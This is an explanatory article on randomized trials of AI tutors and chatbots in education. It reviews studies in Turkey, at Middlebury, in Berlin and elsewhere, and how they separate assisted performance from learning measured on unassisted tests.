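# Randomized trials of AI tutors and the measurement of what assistance leaves behind

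## Performance with help, learning, and how a trial separates them

An AI tutor is a program that explains material to a student, answers questions and comments on the student's work. Since the end of 2022, most new ones have run on large language models. Some schools and companies set up guarded tutors, which are instructed to give hints and withhold full answers. Many students simply use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, which gives full answers when asked. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites figures showing that people of college age send nearly half of ChatGPT's messages, and that more than a quarter of those messages concern learning. Randomized trials of how this help affects students have found gains, losses and no effect, partly because they measured different things.

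Suppose a student works through ten algebra problems with a chatbot and gets nine right. A week later she takes an exam on the same topic without it and gets six out of ten. The nine measures her assisted performance, meaning how well she does the task while the AI is available, so it partly reflects the chatbot's help. The six is her score on an unassisted test, and the drop from nine to six doesn't show that the chatbot harmed her learning. The learning effect is the difference that earlier access to AI makes to scores on an unassisted test. It can't be calculated from her two scores, because it also depends on what she would have got on the exam had she practised without AI. If she would have got four after practising from a textbook, the chatbot raised her score by two marks, but if she would have got eight, it lowered her score by two.

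### Performance and learning

Psychologists distinguished performance from learning long before chatbots existed. The standard statement of the distinction is Soderstrom and Bjork's 2015 review, *Learning Versus Performance*. They define learning as fairly permanent changes in what a person knows or can do that support retention (still being able to do it later) and transfer (doing it in a new setting or on a new problem). Performance is what a teacher can observe during practice or just after it.

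Performance and learning can each change without the other. In 1930 the psychologists Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days, and one group found no food at the end of the maze until day 11. Before that, these rats made as many errors as rats that never got any food. Once the food appeared, their errors fell almost at once to the level of rats that had found food all along. They had been learning the maze during the ten days without food, even though their performance had not shown it.

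The opposite case, where practice goes well but students learn little from it, matters more for AI tutoring. Rohrer and Taylor (2007) taught college students to find the volumes of four unfamiliar solids. One group practised in blocks, finishing the problems on one solid before starting the next, and the other group did the same problems in mixed order. The blocked group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group did better on a test a week later. The difference was 1.34 standard deviations according to *The role of executive function abilities in interleaved vs. blocked learning*, which is a very large gap. The likely reason is that a student who has just done three spheroid problems knows the next one is a spheroid too, and so never practises choosing the formula, which the test requires.

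Samani and Pan (2021), in *Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics*, found the same reversal in an ordinary university course with 350 students. One lecture section had blocked homework for four weeks while the other had mixed homework, and then they swapped. In the second four weeks, students got 76 percent right on blocked homework and 67 percent on mixed. On a surprise test with new and harder problems, the blocked group averaged 27 percent and the mixed group 47 percent. Two sections are very few to compare, but mixed homework won in both halves of the course, so a stronger section cannot explain the result. Students more often reported having learned the material well after blocked assignments, so their opinion is a poor surrogate measure (an easily collected stand-in for the outcome that matters).

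None of these students had an AI assistant, so their results apply to AI only by analogy. Fan (2026) draws that analogy in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, arguing that if people learn partly by recalling, checking and correcting, an assistant that does this work for them also takes away some of the learning. But effort is not valuable in itself. Fan also describes a semester-long trial in which students who got only prompts to reflect revised their work much less often than students who got direct feedback; novices often could not act on the prompts. A chatbot may well spare a student an hour of hunting for a readable explanation, and it is hard to see what the student would have learned from that hour. Theory alone therefore does not establish whether an assistant increases or reduces learning.

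### Four conditions for a test

A researcher can test students while they have the tool, or take it away and test them immediately, after a delay, or on new material. The experiment that Contractor and Reyes ran at Middlebury College, in the United States, in spring 2025 covers the first three of these tests and touches on the fourth. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. One group could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and the other could use web search, Wikipedia and the college library's site.

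Graders rated the AI group's essays 0.34 standard deviations higher. This measures assisted performance, which is the right thing to measure if the student will always have the tool and only the essay counts. It is weak evidence of learning, because the chatbot may have written the better sentences.

Straight after the essay, everyone answered five multiple-choice questions without AI. The comparison group got 56.3 percent right, and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher. Such a test removes the chatbot's contribution, but it also measures whatever the student still remembers from ten minutes earlier. Soderstrom and Bjork describe an experiment in which high-school students studied French vocabulary either for 30 minutes in one sitting or for ten minutes on each of three days. Tests right after studying showed virtually no difference. Seven days later, the students who had spread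 their study out remembered more words, a benefit that the immediate test alone would not have shown.

The Middlebury students came back about a week later to answer ten more questions. The AI group still scored 3.9 points higher than the comparison group, which averaged 50.0. This estimate is less certain than the first one. If AI access made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100.

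New material is the most demanding of the four conditions. It guards against mistaking a memorized solution for understanding. Two of the three problems on each of Samani and Pan's surprise tests required students to combine topics that the homework had never combined. The second essay at Middlebury was a less demanding version, with a new question about the same subject. The AI group's essays were 0.24 standard deviations better, again with some uncertainty.

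An unassisted test also requires that students actually work without help. Two proctors watched each room at Middlebury, but students in the AI group still admitted more often to breaking the rules on the immediate test. When Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted it, the gain on that test fell from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the delayed test a week later, which is another reason to give weight to its result.

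### Random assignment and the comparison group

A randomized trial supplies the missing third score, which is what the AI group would have scored on the exam without the AI. Chance alone decides who gets the AI, so the two groups are alike on average in ability, motivation and everything else, and the comparison group's exam scores can stand in for the missing ones. Students who chose to use a chatbot may already differ from those who did not, for example by being more motivated or by struggling more, so comparing their scores doesn't reliably show the chatbot's effect.

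In schools, researchers often use cluster randomization, which assigns whole classes, instructors or schools. If only half a class had the tutor, those students would share answers with the rest, and a teacher can hardly run two versions of a lesson at once. One trial of mixed mathematics homework, which Samani and Pan cite as the largest of its kind, assigned 54 classes in this way. Students in one class share a teacher and a timetable, so their scores are correlated, and a trial that assigns classes needs more students to reach the same precision as one that assigns students individually.

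The result also depends on the comparator, which is what the other group receives instead of the AI tutor. *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (Kraft, 2020) illustrates this with American preschools. Evaluations found larger effects for the Perry Preschool than for Head Start, partly because nearly all the Perry comparison children stayed at home, while most of the Head Start comparison children went to another centre. Similarly, an excellent AI tutor could show no effect when compared with an excellent human tutor. The 7.2-point gain at Middlebury is relative to web search and Wikipedia.

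Both Middlebury groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, so the experiment measures AI's effect on learning per minute. At home, a student may use the chatbot to finish in ten minutes and then stop studying. A trial that lets students choose how long to study measures the combined effect of AI on learning per minute and on study time, so its result can differ from a laboratory result even if both are correct.

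### Effect sizes in standard deviations

Trials use different tests, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which is the usual spread of scores in a group:

effect size = (average of the AI group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

At Middlebury the 7.2 points came to 0.28 SD, so one SD was about 25 points. Many researchers still judge effect sizes by the conventions of the statistician Jacob Cohen, who called 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large based on a few laboratory experiments, mostly with undergraduates. Kraft collected 1,942 effect sizes from 747 randomized trials of education programs that measured results with standardized tests, and found a median of 0.10 SD. Kraft proposes calling effects below 0.05 small and those of 0.20 or more large. Failure is common. In Kraft (2023), *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters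 Most*, 36 percent of effects fall below 0.05 SD. Researchers at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, also found a median of 0.10 SD across 96 trials in low- and middle-income countries.

This yardstick needs some care with AI trials because many are small and use tests that the researchers wrote themselves, and both features are associated with larger effects. In Kraft's collection, the median effect is 0.24 SD for samples of up to 100 students and 0.03 SD for samples above 2,000. Effects are often two to four times as large on tests that researchers design around their own program as on broad state tests. In the 1980s, Benjamin Bloom's doctoral students reported a gain of 2 SD from three or four weeks of human tutoring in probability or map-making. Recent trials of daily tutoring over a school year found gains 8 to 20 times smaller on standardized mathematics tests.

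A gain of one SD on one test can mean something very different from a gain of one SD on another. In the Middlebury experiment, students in the comparison group, who had no AI, gained 1.02 SD in a single session after half an hour of reading about carbon capture. By the fifth grade, American pupils gain about 0.40 SD or less on standardized tests in a whole school year. The gain in the experiment was larger because it is easy to raise a score on five questions about an unfamiliar topic.

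Even within one trial, the size of a standard deviation (SD) can change between tests. From the first Middlebury test to the second, the AI group's lead fell by almost half in percentage points (7.2 to 3.9) but by only a quarter in SD (0.28 to 0.21), because scores were less spread out on the second test, which had ten questions, than on the first, which had five.

### Being offered a tool and using it

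Some students who are allowed to use a tool never do. At Middlebury, about 70 percent of the students who could use AI did so. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being offered the tool, whether or not the student used it. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of social programs, recommends thinking of it as a program's impact in the real world, where some people ignore what they are offered. This effect is useful to a college deciding whether to allow AI, while a student who has already decided to use it needs to know the effect on users.

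One arrives at the effect on users as follows. Out of 100 students with access, say 70 use the tool and 30 do not. If access changes nothing for the 30, the average change over all 100 is 0.70 times the average change among the 70. Turning this around gives the formula in the lecture slides of the economist Jakiela, *Treatment-on-the-Treated*:

effect on users = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (take-up in the group with access − take-up in the comparison group)

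One example is the share of essay text that a detection program flagged as AI-written. This share measures delegation, which means having the AI produce work the student was meant to do, not learning. Access to AI raised it by 22.2 percentage points. Almost nobody in the comparison group used AI, so the difference in take-up is about 0.70, and dividing 22.2 by 0.70 gives 31.7. Contractor and Reyes, who adjust for students' backgrounds and do not round intermediate figures, get 31.8. The same division applies to the test scores.

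| Outcome at Middlebury | Effect of access | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Essay text flagged as AI-written | 22.2 points | 31.8 points |
| Test at once, without AI | 7.2 points | 10.4 points |
| Test a week later, without AI | 3.9 points | 5.5 points |

The division scales up the margin of error along with the estimate, so the larger figures are no more certain than the smaller ones. They also rest on the assumption that access affects students only through use. If students who could have used ChatGPT but chose not to relaxed, or felt they had to try harder, the formula would count that change as an effect on the users. The result also describes only the people who used the tool because they had access to it. Comparing users with non-users directly would bring back the bias that the lottery removed because, as EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*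 warns, people who do not take up what a trial assigns them are unlikely to be a random subset.

AI use in the comparison group will increasingly complicate these trials. More than 80 percent of Middlebury students already used AI when the experiment began, and only the proctors kept the comparison group from using it. Nobody supervises a term of homework. If 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other used a chatbot, the difference in take-up would be 0.20. The formula divides by that difference, so it would multiply the measured effect and its error by five.

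### Tutoring software before language models

Researchers had worked out most of these methods on older software. An intelligent tutoring system covers one subject, such as school algebra. Its designers write the problems and hints in advance, and the program records each step a student takes, estimates which skills the student has mastered and uses that estimate to choose the next problem. Testing was often part of the design, and Fan reports that one platform has hosted an estimated 147 studies in laboratories and classrooms. Contractor and Reyes summarize earlier research showing that giving students computers and internet access has not consistently raised achievement, while programs that adapt to a student's level or give targeted practice with immediate feedback have done better, particularly in mathematics. These programs could give away an answer through their hints, but they could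 not write a student's essay or solve whatever problem the student typed in. A general chatbot can do both. In a trial in Turkish high schools, students who had one for mathematics practice solved more problems and then did worse on the exam.

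## The Turkish trial: better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports that trial, which ran in autumn 2023 at one large high school. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, Hamsa Bastani explains that the researchers took up the question because teachers were struggling with students who copied homework answers. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes from grades 9 to 11 took part. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the term's mathematics. A 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, contains the prompts, the problems and the full statistical results.

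### A session from start to finish

The teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied, such as combinatorics, and solved an example or two on the board. Students then practised on their own, usually on four or five problems. Only some classes had an AI tutor for this part. Finally, everyone put away their laptops, books and notes and took a four-problem exam. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

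For every exam problem, the teachers had written a practice problem on the same idea. In one eleventh-grade practice problem, students had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. In the matching exam problem, they had to find the line through (1, −2) perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4. A student who understood how the slopes of two lines are related would have had little trouble with the exam problem.

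The trial used cluster randomization, with each class randomly assigned to one of three conditions for all four sessions. The researchers had 52 laptops, enough for two classes at a time, so they used a program that fitted the random assignment to the timetable and kept the groups similar in size. The school places students at random in ordinary classes but not in honours classes, so the main analysis excluded the honours classes. Of the remaining 839 students, 320 practised with only their textbooks and notes, 242 also had a tutor called GPT Base, and 277 also had one called GPT Tutor.

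The laptops opened directly to the tutor, and a teacher and a staff member watched for students who opened anything else. Graduate students from two Turkish universities marked the papers blind, using the teachers' marking scheme.

### The two tutors

Both tutors ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and had the same chat window. They differed only in their hidden instructions. GPT Base's prompt was a few sentences long. It contained the current problem, instructed the model to tutor the student, and added, "Please follow the student's instructions carefully." If a student asked for the answer, GPT Base usually gave a full solution. It was close to a general chatbot, except that students did not need to type in the problem.

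GPT Tutor was a guarded tutor whose prompt required it to ask first what the student had tried and where the student was stuck. Then it had to point out any mistake and give as little information as would help, adding more only if the student still struggled. It was instructed never to give the full solution, even if a student told it to ignore its instructions.

The prompt also contained material from the teachers on each problem. For the parallel-line problem, this included the correct answer (2x − 3y + 13 = 0), the four steps to reach it and a likely mistake, which is to take the slope of the original line as 2 instead of 2/3. For students who had not started, the material included a first question about what they knew of the slopes of parallel lines.

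GPT Tutor's prompt required it to tell students whether their proposed answers were right, which probably raised practice scores. Students could keep trying until the tutor confirmed an answer, then write it down.

### Practice and exam scores

The table shows scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences are intention-to-treat effects, adjusted for students' earlier grades and for the session, grade level, teacher and marker. The standard error in brackets shows how much an estimate would typically vary by chance if the researchers repeated the trial. Values within about two standard errors of the estimate remain plausible.

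| | Textbook group's average | GPT Base, difference | GPT Tutor, difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with AI | 0.284 | +0.137 (0.031) | +0.361 (0.032) |
| Exam, without AI | 0.321 | −0.054 (0.022) | −0.004 (0.013) |

Average practice scores were 48 percent higher with GPT Base than in the textbook group, and 127 percent higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. The GPT Base students did not report having learned less.

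These percentages look dramatic partly because the problems were hard and the averages low. On an exam marked out of 100, the textbook group would have averaged 32 and the GPT Base group about 27. The standard deviation of exam scores in the textbook group was 0.277, so the loss in standard deviations is:

−0.054 ÷ 0.277 ≈ −0.19 SD

Contractor and Reyes give the same figure, and they report −0.01 SD for GPT Tutor. A loss of 0.19 SD is nearly as big as the gains Kraft calls large. However, Kraft's scale comes from standardized tests, and the research team wrote this exam to match the practice problems.

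The loss is also less certain than its fame suggests. Two standard errors either side of the estimate span roughly 3 to 30 percent. In the comparison that the researchers registered before the trial, which left out the adjustments, the GPT Base group scored 0.035 lower on the exam, or about 11 percent. Other analyses, such as those that added the honours classes or students who had skipped the survey, also showed losses, ranging from 0.041 to 0.069.

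The result for GPT Tutor is more precise. The plausible range runs from a loss of about 0.11 SD to a gain of about 0.08 SD, so a large benefit on this exam is unlikely. Students with GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice scores but did no better on the exam than students who had worked from a textbook. Someone choosing a tutor by practice scores would have ranked GPT Tutor first, GPT Base second and the textbook last, even though students with the textbook did better on the exam than students with GPT Base.

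Showing that the guarded design prevented harm requires a direct comparison of the two tutors, because the difference between a clear loss in one group and no clear loss in the other could be due to chance. In the registered analysis, the GPT Tutor group scored 0.028 higher than the GPT Base group on the exam, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 2 times in 100. That figure may slightly overstate the evidence, because the narrow margin of error suggests that the test treated every paper as independent, although classmates' scores are correlated.

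Practical problems do not explain the results. In five class sessions the students never got to use their tutor, for example because the laptops arrived late or the teacher had not realized a session was planned. Leaving those sessions out did not change the exam estimates. About 12 percent of students were absent from a typical session, with no clear difference between the groups.

Losing the laptop just before the exam doesn't explain the GPT Base students' lower exam scores either, because students with GPT Tutor lost theirs too and their scores did not drop. GPT Base students also reported spending about as long on the exam as the textbook group, so they don't seem to have given up early.

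### What students typed

Bastani and colleagues kept all the messages students sent, used software to group similar opening messages on each problem, and labelled the groups by hand. With GPT Base, 31 percent of opening messages were "What is the answer?" or a close variant. Many other students pasted in the question, which GPT Base already had. These two kinds of message made up 67 percent of openings in the first session, 68 percent in the second, 49 percent in the third and 62 percent in the fourth.

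Students with GPT Tutor changed how they used it over the term. Pasted questions made up 31 percent of their opening messages in the first session but only 13 percent by the fourth. By then, the most common opening was an attempted answer, at 24 percent, and another 22 percent of openings asked for help working out how to solve the problem. The researchers label this request a template, so students may have picked ready-made wording, which would make it weaker evidence of thought than it seems.

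GPT Tutor students also sent more messages per problem and spent about two minutes longer in the chat than GPT Base students, who averaged 15.5 minutes. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a tutor that answers a question with another question needs more turns whether or not the student is learning.

The researchers conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch", taking the answers and skipping the thinking that the exam would later require. The students' messages fit this conclusion well, but they don't record what students did with the replies. A student who asks for the answer may copy only the last line or may read the whole solution carefully.

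### Copying or being misled

Another possible reason for the loss is that GPT Base was often wrong. Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it answered correctly 51 percent of the time. In 42 percent of its replies it used a wrong method, which the researchers call a logical error, and in 8 percent it used the right method but miscalculated. Any students who learned wrong methods from these replies would have done worse on the exam even if they had read every line.

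The researchers therefore checked whether students did worse on the problems that GPT Base tended to get wrong. Let L be the share of its answers to a problem with a logical error and A the share with an arithmetic error. Their estimates of the gap between the GPT Base group and the textbook group come to:

practice gap = 0.362 − 0.448 × L − 0.492 × A

exam gap = −0.035 − 0.029 × L − 0.099 × A

In the second equation, L and A refer to the matching practice problem. Putting in the average error rates, 0.42 for L and 0.08 for A, gives a practice gap of about 0.13 and an exam gap of about −0.055, close to the overall results.

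The practice results are strong evidence that students copied from GPT Base. Its users scored 0.36 higher than the textbook group, which had no AI, on a problem it always got right, and about 0.09 lower on a problem where it always used a wrong method. Its arithmetic errors lowered scores about as much as its logical errors did. The researchers infer that many students were not checking its answers, since high-school students know arithmetic fairly well and should otherwise have caught more of those errors. However, arithmetic errors were rare, and the estimate of their effect is imprecise.

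The researchers use the exam equation to look for signs that students were misled, and they find no clear effect of logical errors. The coefficient is −0.029 with a standard error of 0.040, so the true effect could easily be zero. It could also be −0.10, which at an average logical error rate of 42 percent would account for most of the loss on the exam. Because the estimate is this imprecise, it is only weak evidence against an effect.

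Setting both error rates to zero shrinks the exam loss from about 0.055 to 0.035, which would mean that copying caused roughly two-thirds of the harm and errors caused the rest. This split is very rough, because the 0.035 estimate has a standard error of 0.027 and the true value could be zero.

The method also makes it harder to separate the effect of GPT Base's errors from the effect of the kind of problem. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions, so its users could not have been misled by GPT Base's mistakes. Yet they too did worse on the exam where GPT Base's logical errors were common and better where its arithmetic errors were common. The error rates must therefore partly reflect the kind of problem. Copying is still the better explanation, mainly because of the messages and the practice scores, but the exam data are inconclusive.

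### Two changes in one tutor

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base mainly in that it withheld full answers and had correct ones to work from. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI tutors on engineering problems, likewise separates the trial's guardrails into teaching method and technical correctness. The teachers' notes on common mistakes could count as a third difference.

Separating them would have taken at least one more group. Students could have had GPT Base with the correct solutions added to its prompt, so that it still gave answers on request, but correct ones. If that group had also done worse on the exam, the result would have shown that giving answers away was enough to cause harm. A group whose tutor gave hints without having the solutions would have tested the opposite case. The trial shows that the combination avoided the loss, but not which part was necessary.

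This matters outside the experiment because the parts take different amounts of work. Anyone can add an instruction to give only hints. Teachers need time to write out solutions and likely mistakes for every problem, and they can't do it for a problem that a student types in at home.

On practice problems that GPT Base always got right, its estimated lead over the textbook group (0.362) was about the same as GPT Tutor's (0.337). So most of the difference between GPT Base's 48 percent gain in practice and GPT Tutor's 127 percent probably came from correct answers and had little to do with better teaching. The researchers attribute the gap to the teachers' material in GPT Tutor's prompt.

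### A 2023 model

The GPT-4 tutor answered only 51 percent of the school's mathematics problems correctly, which reflects the limits of models at the time. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), about 96 percent of the replies that GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, wrote to students' mistakes were factually correct. GPT-5 also judged the replies, which may have raised its score, and responding to a mistake is a different task from solving a problem, but the gap is too large for these factors to explain.

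Repeating the trial with an accurate chatbot should shrink the exam loss if wrong answers caused much of the harm. If copying caused it, the loss should remain, and it could grow, since students have even less reason to check an assistant that is nearly always right. Practice scores should rise in both cases. According to the first equation above, an error-free GPT Base would have raised them by about 127 percent, the same as GPT Tutor, so practice scores would no longer distinguish the two tutors, although one might still be harming learning.

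A tutor that can solve a problem may still misjudge a correct solution to it. *TrussTutor-Bench* tested how models respond when a student insists that correct work is wrong. The leading models almost always confirmed that the work was correct, but others rejected correct solutions in up to half of cases, including solutions to problems they had solved themselves.

### How far the result applies

Students took each exam straight after practising, so the trial did not measure what they remembered a week or a term later. The textbook group's five-mark lead may have faded or grown by then. The result for GPT Tutor also does not rule out a benefit that appears only later, as one did in the experiment with French vocabulary. Alp Sungu, another of the lead researchers, says in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* (Dolan, 2026) that long-term learning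 needs much more work.

The practice problems were deliberately matched closely to the exam problems so that practice would help students on the exam. The match also made it possible to analyze errors. But it probably made the loss larger, because students who copied answers missed practice on exactly what the exam tested. On a broad end-of-year exam, one practice session would affect everyone's score less, so wasting it would do less harm.

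The exam required more than repetition. In one tenth-grade session, students practised counting the ways to split 12 people into three unnamed teams of four. On the exam, they had to count the ways to split 15 people into three named teams of five. The practice problem required dividing by six, because the same three unnamed teams can be listed in six orders. The exam problem did not, so a student who had only memorized the formula from practice would have got it wrong.

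The incentives during practice may also have encouraged copying. The researchers counted marks for the practice problems towards grades so that students would take both the practice and the exam seriously. A student with GPT Base could earn those marks by copying its answers, as with graded homework. The loss might be smaller where practice carries no marks and students use a chatbot only to understand something, but this trial cannot test that.

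All the evidence comes from mathematics at one school with atypical students. More than three-quarters had two parents with college degrees, and 62 percent had a private tutor. In a planned analysis, the researchers found no clear differences in the exam effects by earlier grades, private tutoring or hours of study. During practice, GPT Base helped weaker students more, adding 0.18 to the scores of those with below-median grades and 0.10 to the scores of the rest. This narrowed the gap between students during practice but not on the exam. Sungu's later trial with a chain of Turkish private schools, described in FutureEd's *From the Field*, concerned teachers' use of AI and so does not replicate this one.

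Dolan also lists novelty among the limits, since most students had known chatbots for less than a year. With more experience, students might learn to use one well. The messages show little sign of this, at least over four sessions. GPT Base students were asking for answers at nearly the same rate at the end as at the beginning, and only the students whose tutor refused to give answers changed their habits.

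Finally, a more sophisticated tutor might have done better than GPT Tutor. Sungu says the team tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering". The example prompt in the working paper supports this description, since it introduces a problem about parallel lines as part of a lesson on conditional propositions, presumably a leftover from another class. Two of the researchers have since helped to test a tutor for Python programming that chooses each student's next problem. According to The Hechinger Report, students with personalized problems did better on the final exam than students who got problems in a fixed order. Both groups had an AI tutor, so this does not show whether either did better than students without one.

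Students with a general chatbot did better on unassisted tests in the Middlebury experiment, which makes it hard to generalize from the Turkish result to all general chatbots. The two experiments differed in subjects, tasks and how students used the tool. At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes found that the most common use was asking for an explanation of a concept, reported for 56 percent of the students with access. In the Turkish school, most students with GPT Base began by asking for the answer or pasting in the question.

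## Short experiments that take the AI away before the test

In the Turkish school, GPT Base raised practice scores and lowered exam scores. Several research teams have since run shorter experiments that also end with an unassisted test. Participants repeatedly did better work with AI during the session. Only one project, a series of online experiments with fraction problems, found a clear loss on the test. The others found a gain or no clear effect.

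### Gains from reading with a chatbot

At Middlebury, students with access to AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test immediately afterward and 0.21 SD higher a week later. In each of eight time slots, Contractor and Reyes randomly assigned students to two computer rooms, then randomly chose which room could use AI. The computers in that room had ChatGPT open and logged in, running GPT-4o. Every student received the same introductory text on their topic, about a five-minute read, and had to write an essay of about 500 words. Correct test answers and well-graded essays both earned tickets in a draw for $100 prizes, which gave students an incentive to learn the material as well as write a good essay.

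Students with access to the AI used it lightly, sending about four messages each on average, counting those who sent none. The comparison group spent 53 percent of its time on writing and 44 percent on reading and searching. Access to the AI reduced the share spent on writing by about five percentage points, and most of that time went to reading and searching.

The gain was mostly in the middle of the score range. About ten more students in every hundred got at least three of the five questions right, while very high and very low scores were about as common as before. Nobody had told the students about the second test, and only 5 percent looked anything up in the meantime, so the lead on that test reflects what they remembered from the session. But the standard error of that lead is 0.12 SD, so the true lead after a week could be anywhere from about zero to more than 0.4 SD.

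*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a similar gain from a Berlin laboratory. The 334 students first read an excerpt from an economics textbook and took a baseline test on it. They then had exactly 25 minutes for a second excerpt of seven pages. One group had only the text, another could also question an AI tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes. The tutor, a commercial product built on GPT-4, searched the course material for relevant passages before it answered. Immediately afterward, the students took a test of 25 multiple-choice questions and earned 25 cents for each correct answer.

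Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those who had only the text. Fischer and colleagues had predicted that delaying access to the tutor would work even better, because students would have to read before they asked. But the delayed group scored only 0.13 SD above the text-only group, a difference chance could explain, and 0.21 SD below the students with full access. If the delay made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the two tutor groups would arise about 7 times in 100. The delay clearly did not help as predicted, but the evidence that it did harm is weaker.

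Judging from the chat records, the worry behind the delay seems to have been misplaced. Students with full access read for almost six minutes on average before their first message, and they asked more as the session went on. Students who had to wait sent a burst of messages as soon as they could, then fewer and fewer. Fischer and colleagues think that questions piled up during the wait, whereas students with full access could clear up difficulties as they arose. Another, simpler explanation is that the delayed group had ten minutes less with a useful tool.

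### Better exercises and the same test scores

In *Less stress, better scores, same learning*, Bassner and colleagues (2026) gave beginning programmers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) a 90-minute Java task. Some had ChatGPT, some had a guarded tutor called Iris, and some had no AI. According to Contractor and Reyes, who summarize the experiment, both AI groups did better on the task. But on a supervised test without AI, all three groups had improved about as much since a pre-test. The ChatGPT group improved by 0.01 SD less than the comparison group, and the Iris group by 0.07 SD less.

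The researchers randomly assigned 452 students, but the analysis covers 275 of them. Losing almost 40 percent of a sample after random assignment can leave the groups unbalanced, for instance if struggling students dropped out more often when they had no AI. The result is therefore less secure than the original sample size suggests.

TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education*, a short summary of the study, warns that unrestricted AI may undermine the struggle that learning needs, and recommends hint-based tutors. The test scores don't support this recommendation, since students with Iris learned no more than students with ChatGPT, though it may still be good advice in general.

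Franco and colleagues (2026) also found no detectable effect among 572 University of Nottingham students learning Esperanto. After a 15-minute lesson, the students had about 20 minutes for practice questions. One group could browse the web, a second could also use ChatGPT freely, and a third had ChatGPT with brief written advice on using it to learn. Contractor and Reyes estimate that, on a paid exam without AI, scores differed from the browsing group's by 0.04 SD for free use and −0.12 SD for use with advice. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero, but with roughly 190 students in each group, an effect of about 0.2 SD for free use is still plausible.

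The students with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions. They still did about as well on the exam, so either they learned more from each question or the extra questions would have taught them little.

### A loss on fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, come closest to repeating the Turkish result. They paid American adults to solve fraction problems online, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and working up to (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, supplied with each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar disappeared without warning after 12 problems, with three still to go. Participants could skip any problem, their pay did not depend on their answers, and anyone who made a mistake saw the correct solution.

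On the last three problems of the first experiment, the AI group solved 57 percent and the comparison group 74 percent. The AI group skipped 20 percent and the comparison group 11 percent. Part of this gap comes from a flaw that Liu and colleagues point out. To exclude people who could not do fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying. Exclusions removed 26 percent of the comparison group and only 3 percent of the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group.

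In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared and used the results to decide whom to exclude. The loss was smaller than in the first experiment but did not disappear. Among 585 people, the AI group solved 71 percent of the final problems and the comparison group 77 percent, a difference of 0.20 SD, close to the 0.19 SD loss in the Turkish study. The AI group skipped 10 percent of the problems and the comparison group 7 percent, a gap that could easily be chance. The evidence that AI makes people give up sooner therefore comes mainly from the flawed first experiment and from a third one on reading comprehension, which reportedly showed the same pattern.

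The Turkish trial left open whether GPT Base's wrong answers caused the loss. In the fraction experiments the AI had the correct solutions, and the people who used it still did worse afterwards, so a loss evidently doesn't require wrong answers.

It is less clear how much of this loss is a loss of skill. Liu and colleagues suggest that the AI accustoms people to instant answers. The AI group had also practised less, and some people may have been annoyed at losing the AI. In the second experiment the comparison group lost a sidebar too, but it held only three worked solutions they had already seen, so they lost nothing useful. Participants earned nothing by trying, so anyone who was annoyed had no reason to make an effort on the last three problems. Turkish students did have a reason, because their exam counted towards their grades.

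### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Work during the session | What the group without AI had | Learning effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury | Reading and an essay, up to 35 minutes | Web search, Wikipedia, library site | +0.28 SD; +0.21 SD a week later |
| Berlin, tutor throughout | Reading, 25 minutes | Textbook excerpt only | +0.34 SD |
| Berlin, tutor delayed | Reading, 25 minutes | Textbook excerpt only | +0.13 SD |
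| Munich, ChatGPT | Programming task, 90 minutes | No AI | −0.01 SD |
| Munich, Iris | Programming task, 90 minutes | No AI | −0.07 SD |
| Nottingham, ChatGPT | Language practice, about 20 minutes | Web browsing | +0.04 SD |
| Online fractions, second experiment | 11 practice problems | Three old worked solutions | −0.20 SD |
| Turkish school, GPT Base | Mathematics problems | Textbook and notes | −0.19 SD |

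These results divide most clearly by type of task. At Middlebury and in Berlin, students had to understand a text, and a chatbot's explanation of a passage contains what the test will cover. In the other experiments, students had to practise a skill, and a finished solution can take the place of the practice. Two small laboratory experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, described by Contractor and Reyes, don't fit this pattern. German students practised Python with ChatGPT, and the AI groups came out ahead by 0.25 and 0.42 SD on a test without it, although chance could explain either result. With so few experiments, other ways of grouping them would fit almost as well.

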